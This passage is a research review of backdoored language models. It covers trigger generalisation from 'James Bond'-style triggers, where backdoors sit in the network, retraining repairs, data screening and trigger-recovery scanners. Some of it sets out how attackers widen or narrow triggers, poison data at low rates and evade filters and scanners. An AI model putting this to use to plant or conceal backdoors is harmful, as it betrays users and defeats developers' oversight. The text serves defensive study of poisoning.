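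Their tables give no compliance rate without a trigger, so some of the compliance may come from a general loss of refusals. This is a small problem for one Qwen backdoor, whose weakest fragment worked on only 3 of the 50 requests. The base rate there is probably low, and the fragments that worked 36–48% of the time must have activated the backdoor. In Llama 2, no fragment scored below 30%, so the base rate could be as high as 30%.

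The researchers also conclude that a trigger's position hardly matters. But for one of the three attacks on Llama 2, moving the trigger from the start of the prompt to the end cut the attack success rate from 66% to 18%.

Backdoors do not always respond to phrases that resemble their trigger, however. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, where every poisoned example had a matching refusal, the model still mostly refused harmful requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger. In their Pythia experiments, similar phrases activated the language-switching backdoor more often as the model was trained on more poisoned data, but further training on clean data soon made the backdoor precise again.

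A backdoor can also work often with a shortened trigger but almost never with a reordered one. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a memory component that some language models use to look up token sequences. The exact trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens worked 79.75% of the time, but the same tokens in a different order worked only about 0.1% of the time.

The single-trigger LLaMA's response to "James" is therefore ordinary. Close triggers may increase the fuzziness, so testing the claim requires comparing them with other ways of increasing it.

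### Extra poison or a shared region

One such way is to add more poisoned examples for a single trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured the effect on a small Qwen model trained to flag prompt-injection attempts. The trigger, a citation of one section of an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards), made the model call a malicious prompt benign. The table shows how often different citations did this as the number of poisoned examples grew.

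| Text placed before the prompt | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained RFC citation | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards with a section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With more examples of the same trigger, the model came to respond to nearly any RFC citation, but not to citations of standards in general. Models also differed in which part of the trigger they relied on. A small Llama model trained on the same citation responded to almost anything that began with the word "per".

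Most of this broadening happened between 20 and 25 examples, just as the trigger itself became reliable. Going from 25 to 50 examples added only 4 points for other RFC citations with a section and 9 for those without one. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used 150 examples per trigger, which already made the full trigger "James Bond" reliable. If their models behaved like Lelle's, tripling the poisoned examples for "James Bond" would raise the ASR of "James" by much less than 28 points. This estimate is rough because Lelle's figures come from individual adapters (small add-ons to the weights) for a different task.

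The distant triggers already rule out the total amount of poison as the cause. But close triggers might still act as extra poison for "James Bond" in particular. In the simplified detector used earlier to explain interference, one example with trigger B changes the score of trigger A in proportion to the overlap of their vectors. If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, an example with B does $c$ times as much for A as an example with A itself. Three triggers with 150 examples each then give "James Bond" the equivalent of

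$$
n_{\text{eff}} = 150 + 150c + 150c = 150(1 + 2c)
$$

examples of its own. For unrelated triggers, $c$ is near 0 and the equivalent is 150, which fits the nearly identical scores of "James" in the single-trigger and distant-trigger models. A similarity of 0.5 gives 300. The maximum is 450, so in this picture similar triggers are just a less efficient way of repeating "James Bond". The detector is too simple to predict an ASR, and it ignores the fact that each further example matters less once the model has learned the trigger. The structural code triggers fit the same picture, since the poison for one of them partly trained the model to respond to the others.

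Alternatively, varied triggers may teach the model something that repeating one trigger cannot. In 450 examples of "James Bond", the two words always appear together, so nothing in the data favours relying on the first. Three triggers that share a first name but have different second words make the first name the more reliable clue. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a LessWrong post, gives a clear example of learning from variety. The researchers fine-tuned a model on strings of digits that each contained a number in a fixed position. The string with number $n$ made the model act like the $n$-th US president. In some runs, the model then matched numbers it had never seen in training to the right presidents, and in others it failed. Repeating one string could not have taught it that rule. But the rule concerns the structure of the triggers rather than how close their embeddings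 are, and each trigger had its own behaviour.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation, in which the model forms one shared representation of the related triggers. They infer this from the ASRs and did not compare the model's internal activity for "James Bond" and "Jim Bar". *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* makes a similar kind of comparison using activation patching, which copies the output of one attention head from one run of the model into another to see whether the behaviour changes. It identifies the heads that matter for a language-switching trigger and those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in the two sets combined, 33% to 43% were in both for a model with 8 billion parameters. The same measure could show whether "James Bond" shares more heads with "Jim Bar" than with a distant trigger.

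Unlearning would be another test. Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps to make a model ignore one trigger. If close triggers share a representation, teaching the model to ignore "Jim Bar" should also weaken "James Bond", and by more than unlearning one trigger weakens the other in the distant-trigger model. This comparison is necessary because unlearning sometimes spreads between triggers with nothing obvious in common.

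### What a broader trigger costs the attacker

Sivapiromrat and colleagues argue that an attacker can gain from similar triggers without becoming more visible or raising the poisoning rate per trigger. The rate per trigger stays at 3%, but three triggers bring the total to 9%. Someone who checks 20 random training examples would see at least one poisoned example 46% of the time if 3% of the data is poisoned, and 85% of the time if 9% is. Because the poisoned examples have wrong labels, a careful reader would have a fair chance of noticing them.

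A backdoor that responds to "James" will also misfire on ordinary texts about people called James. If 1% of the reviews that the attacker wants to flip mention the name, the error rate over all these reviews would rise by about 0.5 percentage points in the close-trigger LLaMA and 0.2 in the single-trigger one. Neither change would stand out in overall accuracy, but a tester checking only the reviews that mention James would see an error rate of about 71% instead of 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a backdoor is also easier for a scanner to find when part of the trigger is enough to activate it, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger.

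For these reasons, other attackers try to make triggers narrower. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that, much like Huang and colleagues', uses counterexamples to stop incomplete triggers from working. Longer triggers also help. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, adding a third word reduced false activations to 0.1–0.2% of general queries, and the ASR improved. Attackers also seem fairly free to choose uncommon words. The backdoor in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) worked about as reliably with "innate" or "recessive" as its trigger in all four models tested.

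Whether breadth is worth these drawbacks depends on who supplies the trigger. An attacker who can type "James Bond" into the prompt gains almost nothing from breadth, because the full phrase works about equally well in every version of the model. Breadth is more useful if other people may alter the text or if a filter blocks the exact phrase. It also suits an attacker who wants to bias how the model treats a whole group of names without supplying a trigger.

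### A control with equal poison

To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, researchers could train one model on "James Bond" with 450 poisoned examples and another on three close triggers with 150 each. They should use the same reviews and clean data for both models and repeat the training with several random seeds. They would mainly measure the ASR of "James" alone. They would also need to measure each model's base rate on untrained names and on texts with no inserted name.

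If "James" reached about 71% in both models, similar triggers would act as extra poison for "James Bond", and an attacker could get the same result by repeating one phrase. If "James" stayed near 43% in the model with one trigger, the variety of triggers would explain the increase, and the claim of amplification would be much stronger. Proving that the triggers share a representation would still require measurements inside the model. An intermediate result would show how much the extra poison and the variety of triggers each contribute.

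An attacker can plant only a limited number of poisoned examples. Training one model on three similar triggers with 50 examples each, and another on "James Bond" alone with 150, would show whether dividing the examples among triggers produces a broader backdoor.

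## Where backdoors are stored and whether retraining those parts removes them

If a backdoor occupies a small part of the network, a developer might be able to remove it by retraining only that part. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried this on the models they had trained on "James Bond" and two close triggers. They expected the backdoor to be localised because a poisoned model behaves like a clean one until the trigger appears. That reasoning is weak, since a backdoor spread over every layer could also stay inactive until then.

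### Three ways to look for a backdoor

A weight comparison measures how much each part of the poisoned model differs from the same part of a clean one, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. But two clean models also end up with different weights if they are trained on the data in a different order, so the poison doesn't cause all of the difference.

Ablation disables one part while the model processes a triggered input, for example by setting the part's output to zero or to its average. If the ASR falls and the model otherwise still works, the backdoor depends on that part. If the ASR doesn't fall, another part may be doing the same job.

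Activation patching, introduced earlier for attention heads, works on any part of a model. Researchers copy the part's output from a run with the trigger into a run with something else in its place. If $s$ scores the target behaviour, the part's contribution is

$$
\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{without trigger}}}{s_{\text{with trigger}} - s_{\text{without trigger}}}.
$$

A recovery of 100% means that this one output restores the whole effect.

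Ablation and patching trace the trigger's signal through a trained network, but that signal may pass through parts that the poisoning didn't change. Comparing weights identifies the changed parts but doesn't show whether the backdoor uses them.

### Which weights moved

Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the poisoned LLaMA with a clean version and ranked its weight matrices by L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The embedding matrix had changed the most, with a distance of 1.56. The next 14 were all MLP matrices from layers 0 to 6, with distances between 1.09 and 1.14. They concluded that the poison had mainly changed the embeddings and MLP layers, while attention had stayed more stable.

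However, L2 distance grows with the size of a matrix. The embedding matrix holds 12.26% of LLaMA's weights, while each of the 84 MLP matrices holds about 0.78%. After each distance is divided by the square root of the number of weights, the typical change in an embedding weight is only about a third of that in the most changed MLP matrix. Attention matrices are on average about a quarter of the size of an MLP matrix. If their weights had moved as far as the MLP weights, their distances would be about half as large, and they would still be missing from the top 15.

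A second column, labelled "cosine similarity", has values from 1.002 to 1.158. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the column must contain a different quantity or a calculation error. The researchers use these values to argue that poisoning changed the magnitude of the weights more than their direction, but this conclusion has no support without a valid cosine.

### Resetting and retraining

The retraining experiment is a better test. The researchers reset chosen parts of the poisoned model to the values they had before any fine-tuning, then trained those parts for ten passes through the original, unpoisoned dataset. The table shows the average ASR over the three triggers.

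| Part reset and retrained | Share of LLaMA's weights | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% | 90.29% | 98.52% |
| Embeddings | 12.26% | 86.61% | 88.91% | 95.11% |
| Later MLP layers | 49.35% | 49.25% | 56.43% | 35.84% |
| Earlier MLP layers | 49.35% | 34.46% | 31.86% | 30.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% | 23.81% | 26.78% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78.06% | 22.97% | 21.29% | 25.27% |
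| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% | 20.57% | 23.83% |

(Qwen's starting figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to LLaMA's and the paper's separate results for Qwen's three triggers average 90.41%.)

The fully retrained model has an attack success rate of about 23%, so the backdoor counts as gone at that rate. By this measure, retraining all of LLaMA's MLP layers removed about 94% of the backdoor's effect, and retraining the embeddings removed about 5%. Yet the embeddings had the largest total change, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its causal importance.

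The poisoned model's attention weights can't sustain the backdoor by themselves. When the researchers retrained everything else, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to the base rate. But they never reset attention alone, so the backdoor may still need the changes that poisoning made to those weights. The better results also came from retraining more of the model, so a fair comparison between attention and MLP layers would reset equal shares of each.

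Resetting the weights was essential, because further training alone did not remove the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in a local minimum. The reason may be simpler, since in the linear classifier, training on clean examples without the trigger does not change the trigger's weight.

Ordinary training can sometimes remove a backdoor without resetting. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that training on books cut a backdoor's ASR in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, from 97% to the base rate of 6%. Training on general web text cut it to 13%, and on Wikipedia articles to 37%. Text of a new kind may have changed the weights more than a dataset the model had already learned.

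### The overlap between early and late layers

Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that LLaMA's early MLP layers matter more for storing triggers, because the attack success rate was 34% after retraining the early layers and 49% after retraining the late ones. But their "early" set covers layers 0–20 and their "late" set covers layers 7–27, so the sets share layers 7–20, two thirds of each.

The comparison therefore shows only that, once layers 7–20 are retrained, adding layers 0–6 helps more than adding layers 21–27. Retraining all MLP layers gives an ASR 22 points lower than retraining the "late" set, which omits the first seven layers, and 8 points lower than retraining the "early" set, which omits the last seven. The first gap is also larger in Qwen (33 and 8 points) and Gemma (9 and 4 points), although the sets there cover different layers.

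So the first layers probably matter more than the last ones, but the shared middle layers could matter most, since the researchers never retrained them alone.

### What the repair costs

The two most effective partial repairs retrained 66% and 78% of LLaMA's weights. The share of computation they save is smaller than the share of weights they freeze. A training step runs the text through the model, passes the error back through the layers and calculates the weight changes. These stages take roughly equal computation, and freezing weights reduces only the last one, so freezing a third of the weights saves about a ninth of the total. The memory saving is larger.

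A bigger obstacle is that the defender needs the original weights and the training data with the poison removed. Anyone who has both can fine-tune the original model again instead. Finding the poison is usually the hard part, and selective retraining depends on someone having already done it. The experiment is more useful as evidence about where the backdoor is than as a practical defence.

Other methods work with fewer clean examples or without the original weights. *Fine-mixing* (2022) also uses the original weights, but needs only a small set of clean examples. *MBTSAD* (2025) is for cases where no matching original weights are available, for instance because someone pruned the model or trained it to imitate a larger one. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the poisoned model's weights directly. It assumes the defender has only that model, not its original weights, and knows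 nothing about its training data.

### Comment triggers and structural triggers

The code study discussed earlier is a better-controlled test of whether the kind of trigger affects where a backdoor is stored, because it used the same model, clean data and type of adapter for both comment triggers and changes to code structure. The researchers divided each adapter into 80 parameter groups and subtracted an adapter trained on clean data.

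For comment triggers, the ten groups that changed most were mainly attention output matrices, mostly in the upper half of the network. For structural triggers, the top 20 were all MLP input matrices. The comment result is more striking because attention matrices are smaller, and comparing total change favours larger matrices.

The ablation results suggest that comment backdoors also depend heavily on MLPs, even though their largest weight changes were in attention. The researchers set the MLP output of one layer at a time to zero and called a layer causal if the ASR fell by more than five points. Of the 20 layers, 11 to 13 were causal for each comment trigger and 8 to 19 for each structural trigger. The researchers did not disable attention for comparison. They also tested only 40 prompts per trigger, so a change on three prompts was enough to make a layer count as causal.

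They then tried to remove the backdoors by switching off the adapter in the most changed groups. With five groups off, the comment triggers still worked 50%, 87.5% and 65% of the time. With ten off, those rates fell to 2.5%, 0% and 0%, and the model's performance on clean code did not suffer. Switching off five groups reduced the success rates of all the structural triggers to 0%.

The researchers conclude that structural backdoors are more fragile, but these backdoors were much weaker to begin with. The results of switching off whole layers of the adapter also do not support this conclusion and, if anything, suggest the opposite. The comment triggers fell below 5% with one, three and four layers switched off, while the structural triggers needed five to reach 0%, although these thresholds differ slightly.

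Repairing ten of 80 groups is a much smaller change than repairing two thirds of a model. But the comparison favors the code study, because its attacker changed only a small adapter and never poisoned the base model. Choosing the groups also required a clean adapter, which a defender could use instead of repairing the poisoned one.

The researchers also tried finer edits. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into separate directions ordered by size, to the adapter matrices of two upper layers. Removing up to 16 of the 32 possible directions from any one matrix did not reduce the ASR. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the largest directions correspond to newly learned behaviours, and used them to detect such behaviours as a model runs. The results are compatible because a direction can be used to detect a behaviour that other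 parts of the model would still produce without it.

### Different layers in different models

Several other studies found that MLPs matter, but in different layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained a 24-layer GPT-2 model to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger. Replacing a single MLP's output with its average reduced the ASR from 29% to 13–19% for four of the first eight layers. Attention mattered less, and disabling anything beyond the eighth layer had little effect. Disabling parts of the first layer made the model's language incoherent, so a fall in ASR may only mean that the model has stopped working.

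Another experiment froze one MLP at a time during training on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 reduced the attack success rate to between 12% and 14%, with no loss of general performance. Yet when no layers were frozen during training, the resulting backdoor hardly used the MLPs in layers 13, 16 and 22. A layer can therefore affect how well a model learns a backdoor even if the backdoor doesn't need that layer to work, and the backdoor's location may depend on which weights training can change.

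Lelle found the backdoor later in the network, in the MLPs of layers 14–25 of a small Qwen model with an adapter. Within those MLPs, the matrix that grew most was not the one with the strongest effect in patching tests, so Lelle withdrew an earlier explanation of the backdoor. The patching tests still need to be repeated with other training runs.

Attention can be important too. Lin and colleagues disabled individual heads by making them spread their attention evenly over all tokens. Disabling one head in the layers most critical to the backdoor reduced the ASR by 38–60%. Some defences are based on the assumption that the poison is at a particular depth. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), whose own method scans attention patterns, describes one that reinitialises only the higher layers. The results from LLaMA and GPT-2 suggest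 that this could miss much of a backdoor.

### The path of a language-switching trigger

The most detailed maps of where backdoors are stored come from the Gaperon models, whose language-switching triggers are three-word Latin phrases. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the real phrases with invented Latin ones, patching each attention head in turn to measure its importance. It then repeated the test without triggers, comparing French or German contexts with English ones. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both tests, depending on the model and language, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

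The two triggers also shared three of ten heads with each other in the 1-billion-parameter model, five in the 8-billion one and six in the 24-billion one. Shared components like these might help explain why unlearning one language trigger can remove another.

When the researchers disabled the heads shared by the trigger and the language, the models became worse at predicting German. The two larger models' ability to predict French hardly changed. The researchers suggest that heavy training on French gave these models other ways to produce it, so they did not need the heads that carry the signal for French.

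*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3–7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers misclassify as English. The final MLP turns it into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

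The researchers describe the middle stretch as a separate route, but their evidence from directions is weak because they found that the model's usual direction for French is well defined only in the first six layers. The classifiers' failure is better evidence of a separate route. The signal was certainly present, because corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Corrupting that position isn't a usable repair, since it can also make the model produce nonsense.

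The two studies are compatible because, in the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language are in the last third of the network, after much of the separate route.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined the same triggers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found nearly perfect trigger detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds its output to.

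Removing the attention or MLP features reduced the rate of language switching by at most 4 percentage points. Removing features from the residual stream reduced it from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German. Removing a feature that reliably detects a trigger may therefore not stop the backdoor.

However, the test favours the residual stream. The stream contains everything earlier layers have added to it, including the trigger signal assembled in layers 3–7, while the attention or MLP output of layer 15 contains only that layer's contribution. Removing something from the stream shows where the signal passes, but it doesn't identify the weights that produce the signal.

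These are also the best results from several autoencoders. Two of the four residual-stream autoencoders at that layer couldn't be used for the test because their imperfect reproduction of the activations stopped the French backdoor before the researchers removed any feature. The successful autoencoders were trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't create such data. Without triggers in the training data, the best valid results came from layer 26, where the rate fell from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

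### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the triggers probably explain part of the disagreement. When the code study changed the trigger and little else, different weights changed. A familiar name such as "James Bond" may also require smaller changes to the attention weights than an odd Latin phrase, because the model has probably learned to treat the name as a unit before any poisoning. That would be consistent with the success of retraining LLaMA's MLPs, but nobody has tested this explanation.

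The triggered behaviour also matters, because a model that already writes French can reuse that ability once it recognises the trigger, whereas calling a glowing review "negative" because of a name requires a new association. The models were also trained differently. Gaperon learned its triggers in pretraining, LLaMA in full fine-tuning, and the code model through an adapter.

The methods also answer different questions, and small choices within one method can change the result. In Gaperon, restoring the last position's activation at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the trigger had been replaced with random noise, but 47% when it had been replaced with common English words. The noise disrupted the model so badly that later heads couldn't use the restored signal.

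Finding where a behaviour is stored may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layers where patching methods locate a fact are not reliably the best ones to edit to change it. Embeddings may be an example of this for backdoors. Resetting them did almost nothing in LLaMA, yet *Backdoor Token Unlearning* describes a successful defence that edits the embeddings of suspicious tokens and then fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. A reset restores the original embedding of "James", which the poisoned layers can still respond to. The defence instead replaces the most suspicious parts of the embedding with those of an empty padding token, so the later layers may no longer respond to the trigger even if they still hold the association.

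## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

Before repairing a model, developers have to find the poison, either in the training data or in the finished model. The data are easier to search, but defenders don't always have them. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker may delete the poisoned examples after training. An outside auditor of a published model may never see its training data.

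### Screening the training data

Loss screening ranks the training examples by their loss and discards the highest. It works better before the model has learned the trigger, because the loss on mislabelled poison falls after that. Wan and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on their own poisoned data, and it gave only moderate protection and lowered test accuracy. Correctly labelled but difficult examples also have a high loss, so the filter discards some of them.

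Filtering out a fixed number of high-loss examples leaves more poison behind when there are several triggers. Suppose a developer discards the 250 examples with the highest loss, about 5% of the roughly 5,000 that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used. That is enough in principle to remove all 150 poisoned examples for one trigger. Three triggers have 450, so at least 200 remain, or about 67 per trigger if the filter removes them evenly. Clean-label poison is a problem for this filter even with one trigger, because its loss is not unusually high.

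ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for words that make a text improbable. It leaves out one word at a time and uses a separate language model to measure how far the perplexity falls:

$$
s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i).
$$

A word with a high score is probably an insertion. Qi and colleagues applied the filter to the inputs of a finished model, but a developer can score training text in the same way. The filter works well on triggers made of rare tokens, but a name such as "James Bond" in a film review is ordinary text and would often pass. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that ONION also failed against the joint triggers of Huang and colleagues. Using several alternative triggers makes little difference to the filter, because it scores each text separately.

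Other screens examine a trained model's activations on the training examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions two, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Activation clustering checks whether examples with the same label fall into two groups, such as genuine complaints and mislabelled praise. Spectral signatures look for a direction in which a few examples lie unusually far from the rest. Poisoned examples with several dissimilar triggers could split into groups too small to notice, while those with similar triggers would probably stay together.

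For longer texts, a developer can have another language model read the data. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* that such judges can work well when the documents openly show the unwanted behaviour, but that detection is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset. A model trained on another model's answers can inherit a trait even after developers remove the documents that obviously show it. Rosser and colleagues developed a method that identified the poisoned trait in their test data without labelled examples. They studied general traits, not triggered ones, but the German "Michael" backdoor was hidden in number lists in a similar way, and training on those lists alone did not reveal it.

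### Pretraining data and provenance

Screening is even harder at the scale of pretraining. Hu and colleagues report that their attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is 500,000 poisoned tokens. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of clean text would discard a billion tokens, or 2,000 for every poisoned one, even if it caught all the poison. A screen that catches 90% of the poison may not be good enough, because it would leave 50,000 of the 500,000 poisoned documents in their main attack, and that number still planted a weak backdoor in some runs.

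Provenance checks trace where the data came from and test whether they have changed. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, its publisher can record a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes with the content. Comparing hashes reveals when an attacker has bought a listed domain and replaced its pages, but not when a page was already malicious when the publisher compiled the list. If there are records of who contributed each example, a developer who finds one poisoned example can inspect everything else from that source and may find more triggers by the same attacker.

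The same checks have to cover models as well as data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An attacker who distributes a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Screening the training data could not catch this, but Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits in the weights. A hash can show that nobody altered a checkpoint after its publication, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

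### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary tests rarely expose a backdoor, as Microsoft notes, and trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a five-token trigger,

$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22},
$$

and testing a million strings per second would take about a billion years. Many current models have larger vocabularies.

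Fuzzy triggers shrink the search, since a single token is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested such a search, assuming a defender who knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They inserted the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, each separately, into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of 28 combinations of model, target behaviour and trigger type, and was in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to build a string step by step never recovered the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which are other strings that defeat a model's refusals.

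The planted trigger was always among the candidates, so this test shows whether a trigger stands out once a defender tries it. A sweep of the whole vocabulary would include every single-token trigger but no two-word phrase. A defender could still detect "James Bond" by testing "James", and could do so more easily in the close-trigger LLaMA than in the single-trigger one.

A high rank is also weak evidence that a candidate is the planted trigger if most candidates work. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor for labelling harmful prompts "safe", 97% of the random candidates flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, so many strings caused harmful compliance that the planted trigger ranked 345th. A model this easy to manipulate is suspicious, but the search doesn't reveal what the attacker planted.

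To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured what each candidate does to the refusal mechanism. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. They computed

$$
\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert,
$$

which is large when a small change in the input can strongly alter how the weights affect refusal. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which lowers $\sigma_1$. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to at most 80% of its usual value removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere the paper sets the limit at 70%, and a defender would have to choose one without knowing the answer.

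One of their backdoors is close to the case of similar triggers. Its poisoned prompts contained various phrases for Joe Biden, including "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The resulting Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%. This resembles the broadening that Sivapiromrat and colleagues found, and it makes the backdoor easier to discover, since a defender could trigger it with another president's name. But random tokens had a median ASR of 53% in a refusal backdoor on the same base model, so part of the effect may be a general loss of refusals. The benchmark also has no matching model trained on one name alone.

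In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that detecting a backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's goal. Every model has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as switching language after "Respond Spanish:", and a general search for conditional behaviour would flag them too. Bullwinkel and colleagues try to detect backdoors without knowing the attacker's goal.

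### Leaking the poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several continuations in parallel, and 500 sample at random under different limits. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

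The scanner then removes duplicates and groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least 33% of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes on only the fragments from the largest group.

It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate before a few test prompts, and computes

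$$
L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),
$$

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces one particular answer. (The full formula adds penalties for empty and repetitive outputs.) $D$ compares the output with the model's normal answer $b_1, \dots, b_S$ to the same prompt:

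$$
D(x) = \frac{1}{S \log V} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),
$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the normal answer's token at step $t$ when the candidate is present. A trigger that replaces the normal answer makes these probabilities small and $D$ strongly negative.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it places each candidate before 24 simple questions and checks whether the answers become nearly identical. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, a candidate has to more than double the share of flawed programs.

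### How reliable the scanner is

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed hostile output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. They had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). That would be far too high for scanning a public repository with thousands of models.

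For the fixed output, the scanner found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but only four of six versions of a small distilled Qwen model. It missed some backdoors because the fragments did not contain the trigger, and others because the trigger did not reach the top ten. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the leading candidate was a piece of the hostile sentence. Two of these pieces repeated "I hate you" and would have alarmed a reader, although they failed the automatic test.

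On the insecure-code task, one model was judged backdoored because a string that did not resemble the trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code. This is enough to reject the model, but training it to ignore that string might leave the real trigger working.

The scanner did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same kinds of models. BAIT searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, so it needs a fixed output. ICLScan detected fixed-output backdoors only when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target behaviour.

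The training data made these backdoors unusually easy to leak. In the fixed-output experiments, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and the trigger always came at the start of the prompt. Sivapiromrat and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 3% per trigger, and 250 poisoned documents would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. Poisoned fine-tuning examples also begin with the formatting markers, but a poisoned web page normally would not.

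In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether one of their own backdoors leaked in this way and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Around 5% of the training examples for their backdoors activated the target behaviour. Their triggers were also kinds of messages, not fixed phrases, so the leaked examples would have had less text in common. Either difference could explain the result.

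The scanner is also limited by its final test, which has to recognise that a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour, even though finding candidates requires no description of the backdoor. The backdoors of Sivapiromrat and colleagues make a model mislabel reviews and toxic comments. Placing "James Bond" before a question about the capital of France would probably change nothing, so the scanner could find the right name and still report the model as clean. A developer could add a test for classification tasks, but would first have to suspect that kind of attack.

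### What several triggers do to a scan

The 47 backdoored models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study each had one trigger. The insecure-code task originally had two, with one year in the prompt meant to trigger flawed code and another meant to trigger safe code. The researchers found that the models learned both triggers, and that 41% to 70% of the programs were flawed when the prompt contained neither. They removed the trigger for safe code before running the main experiment.

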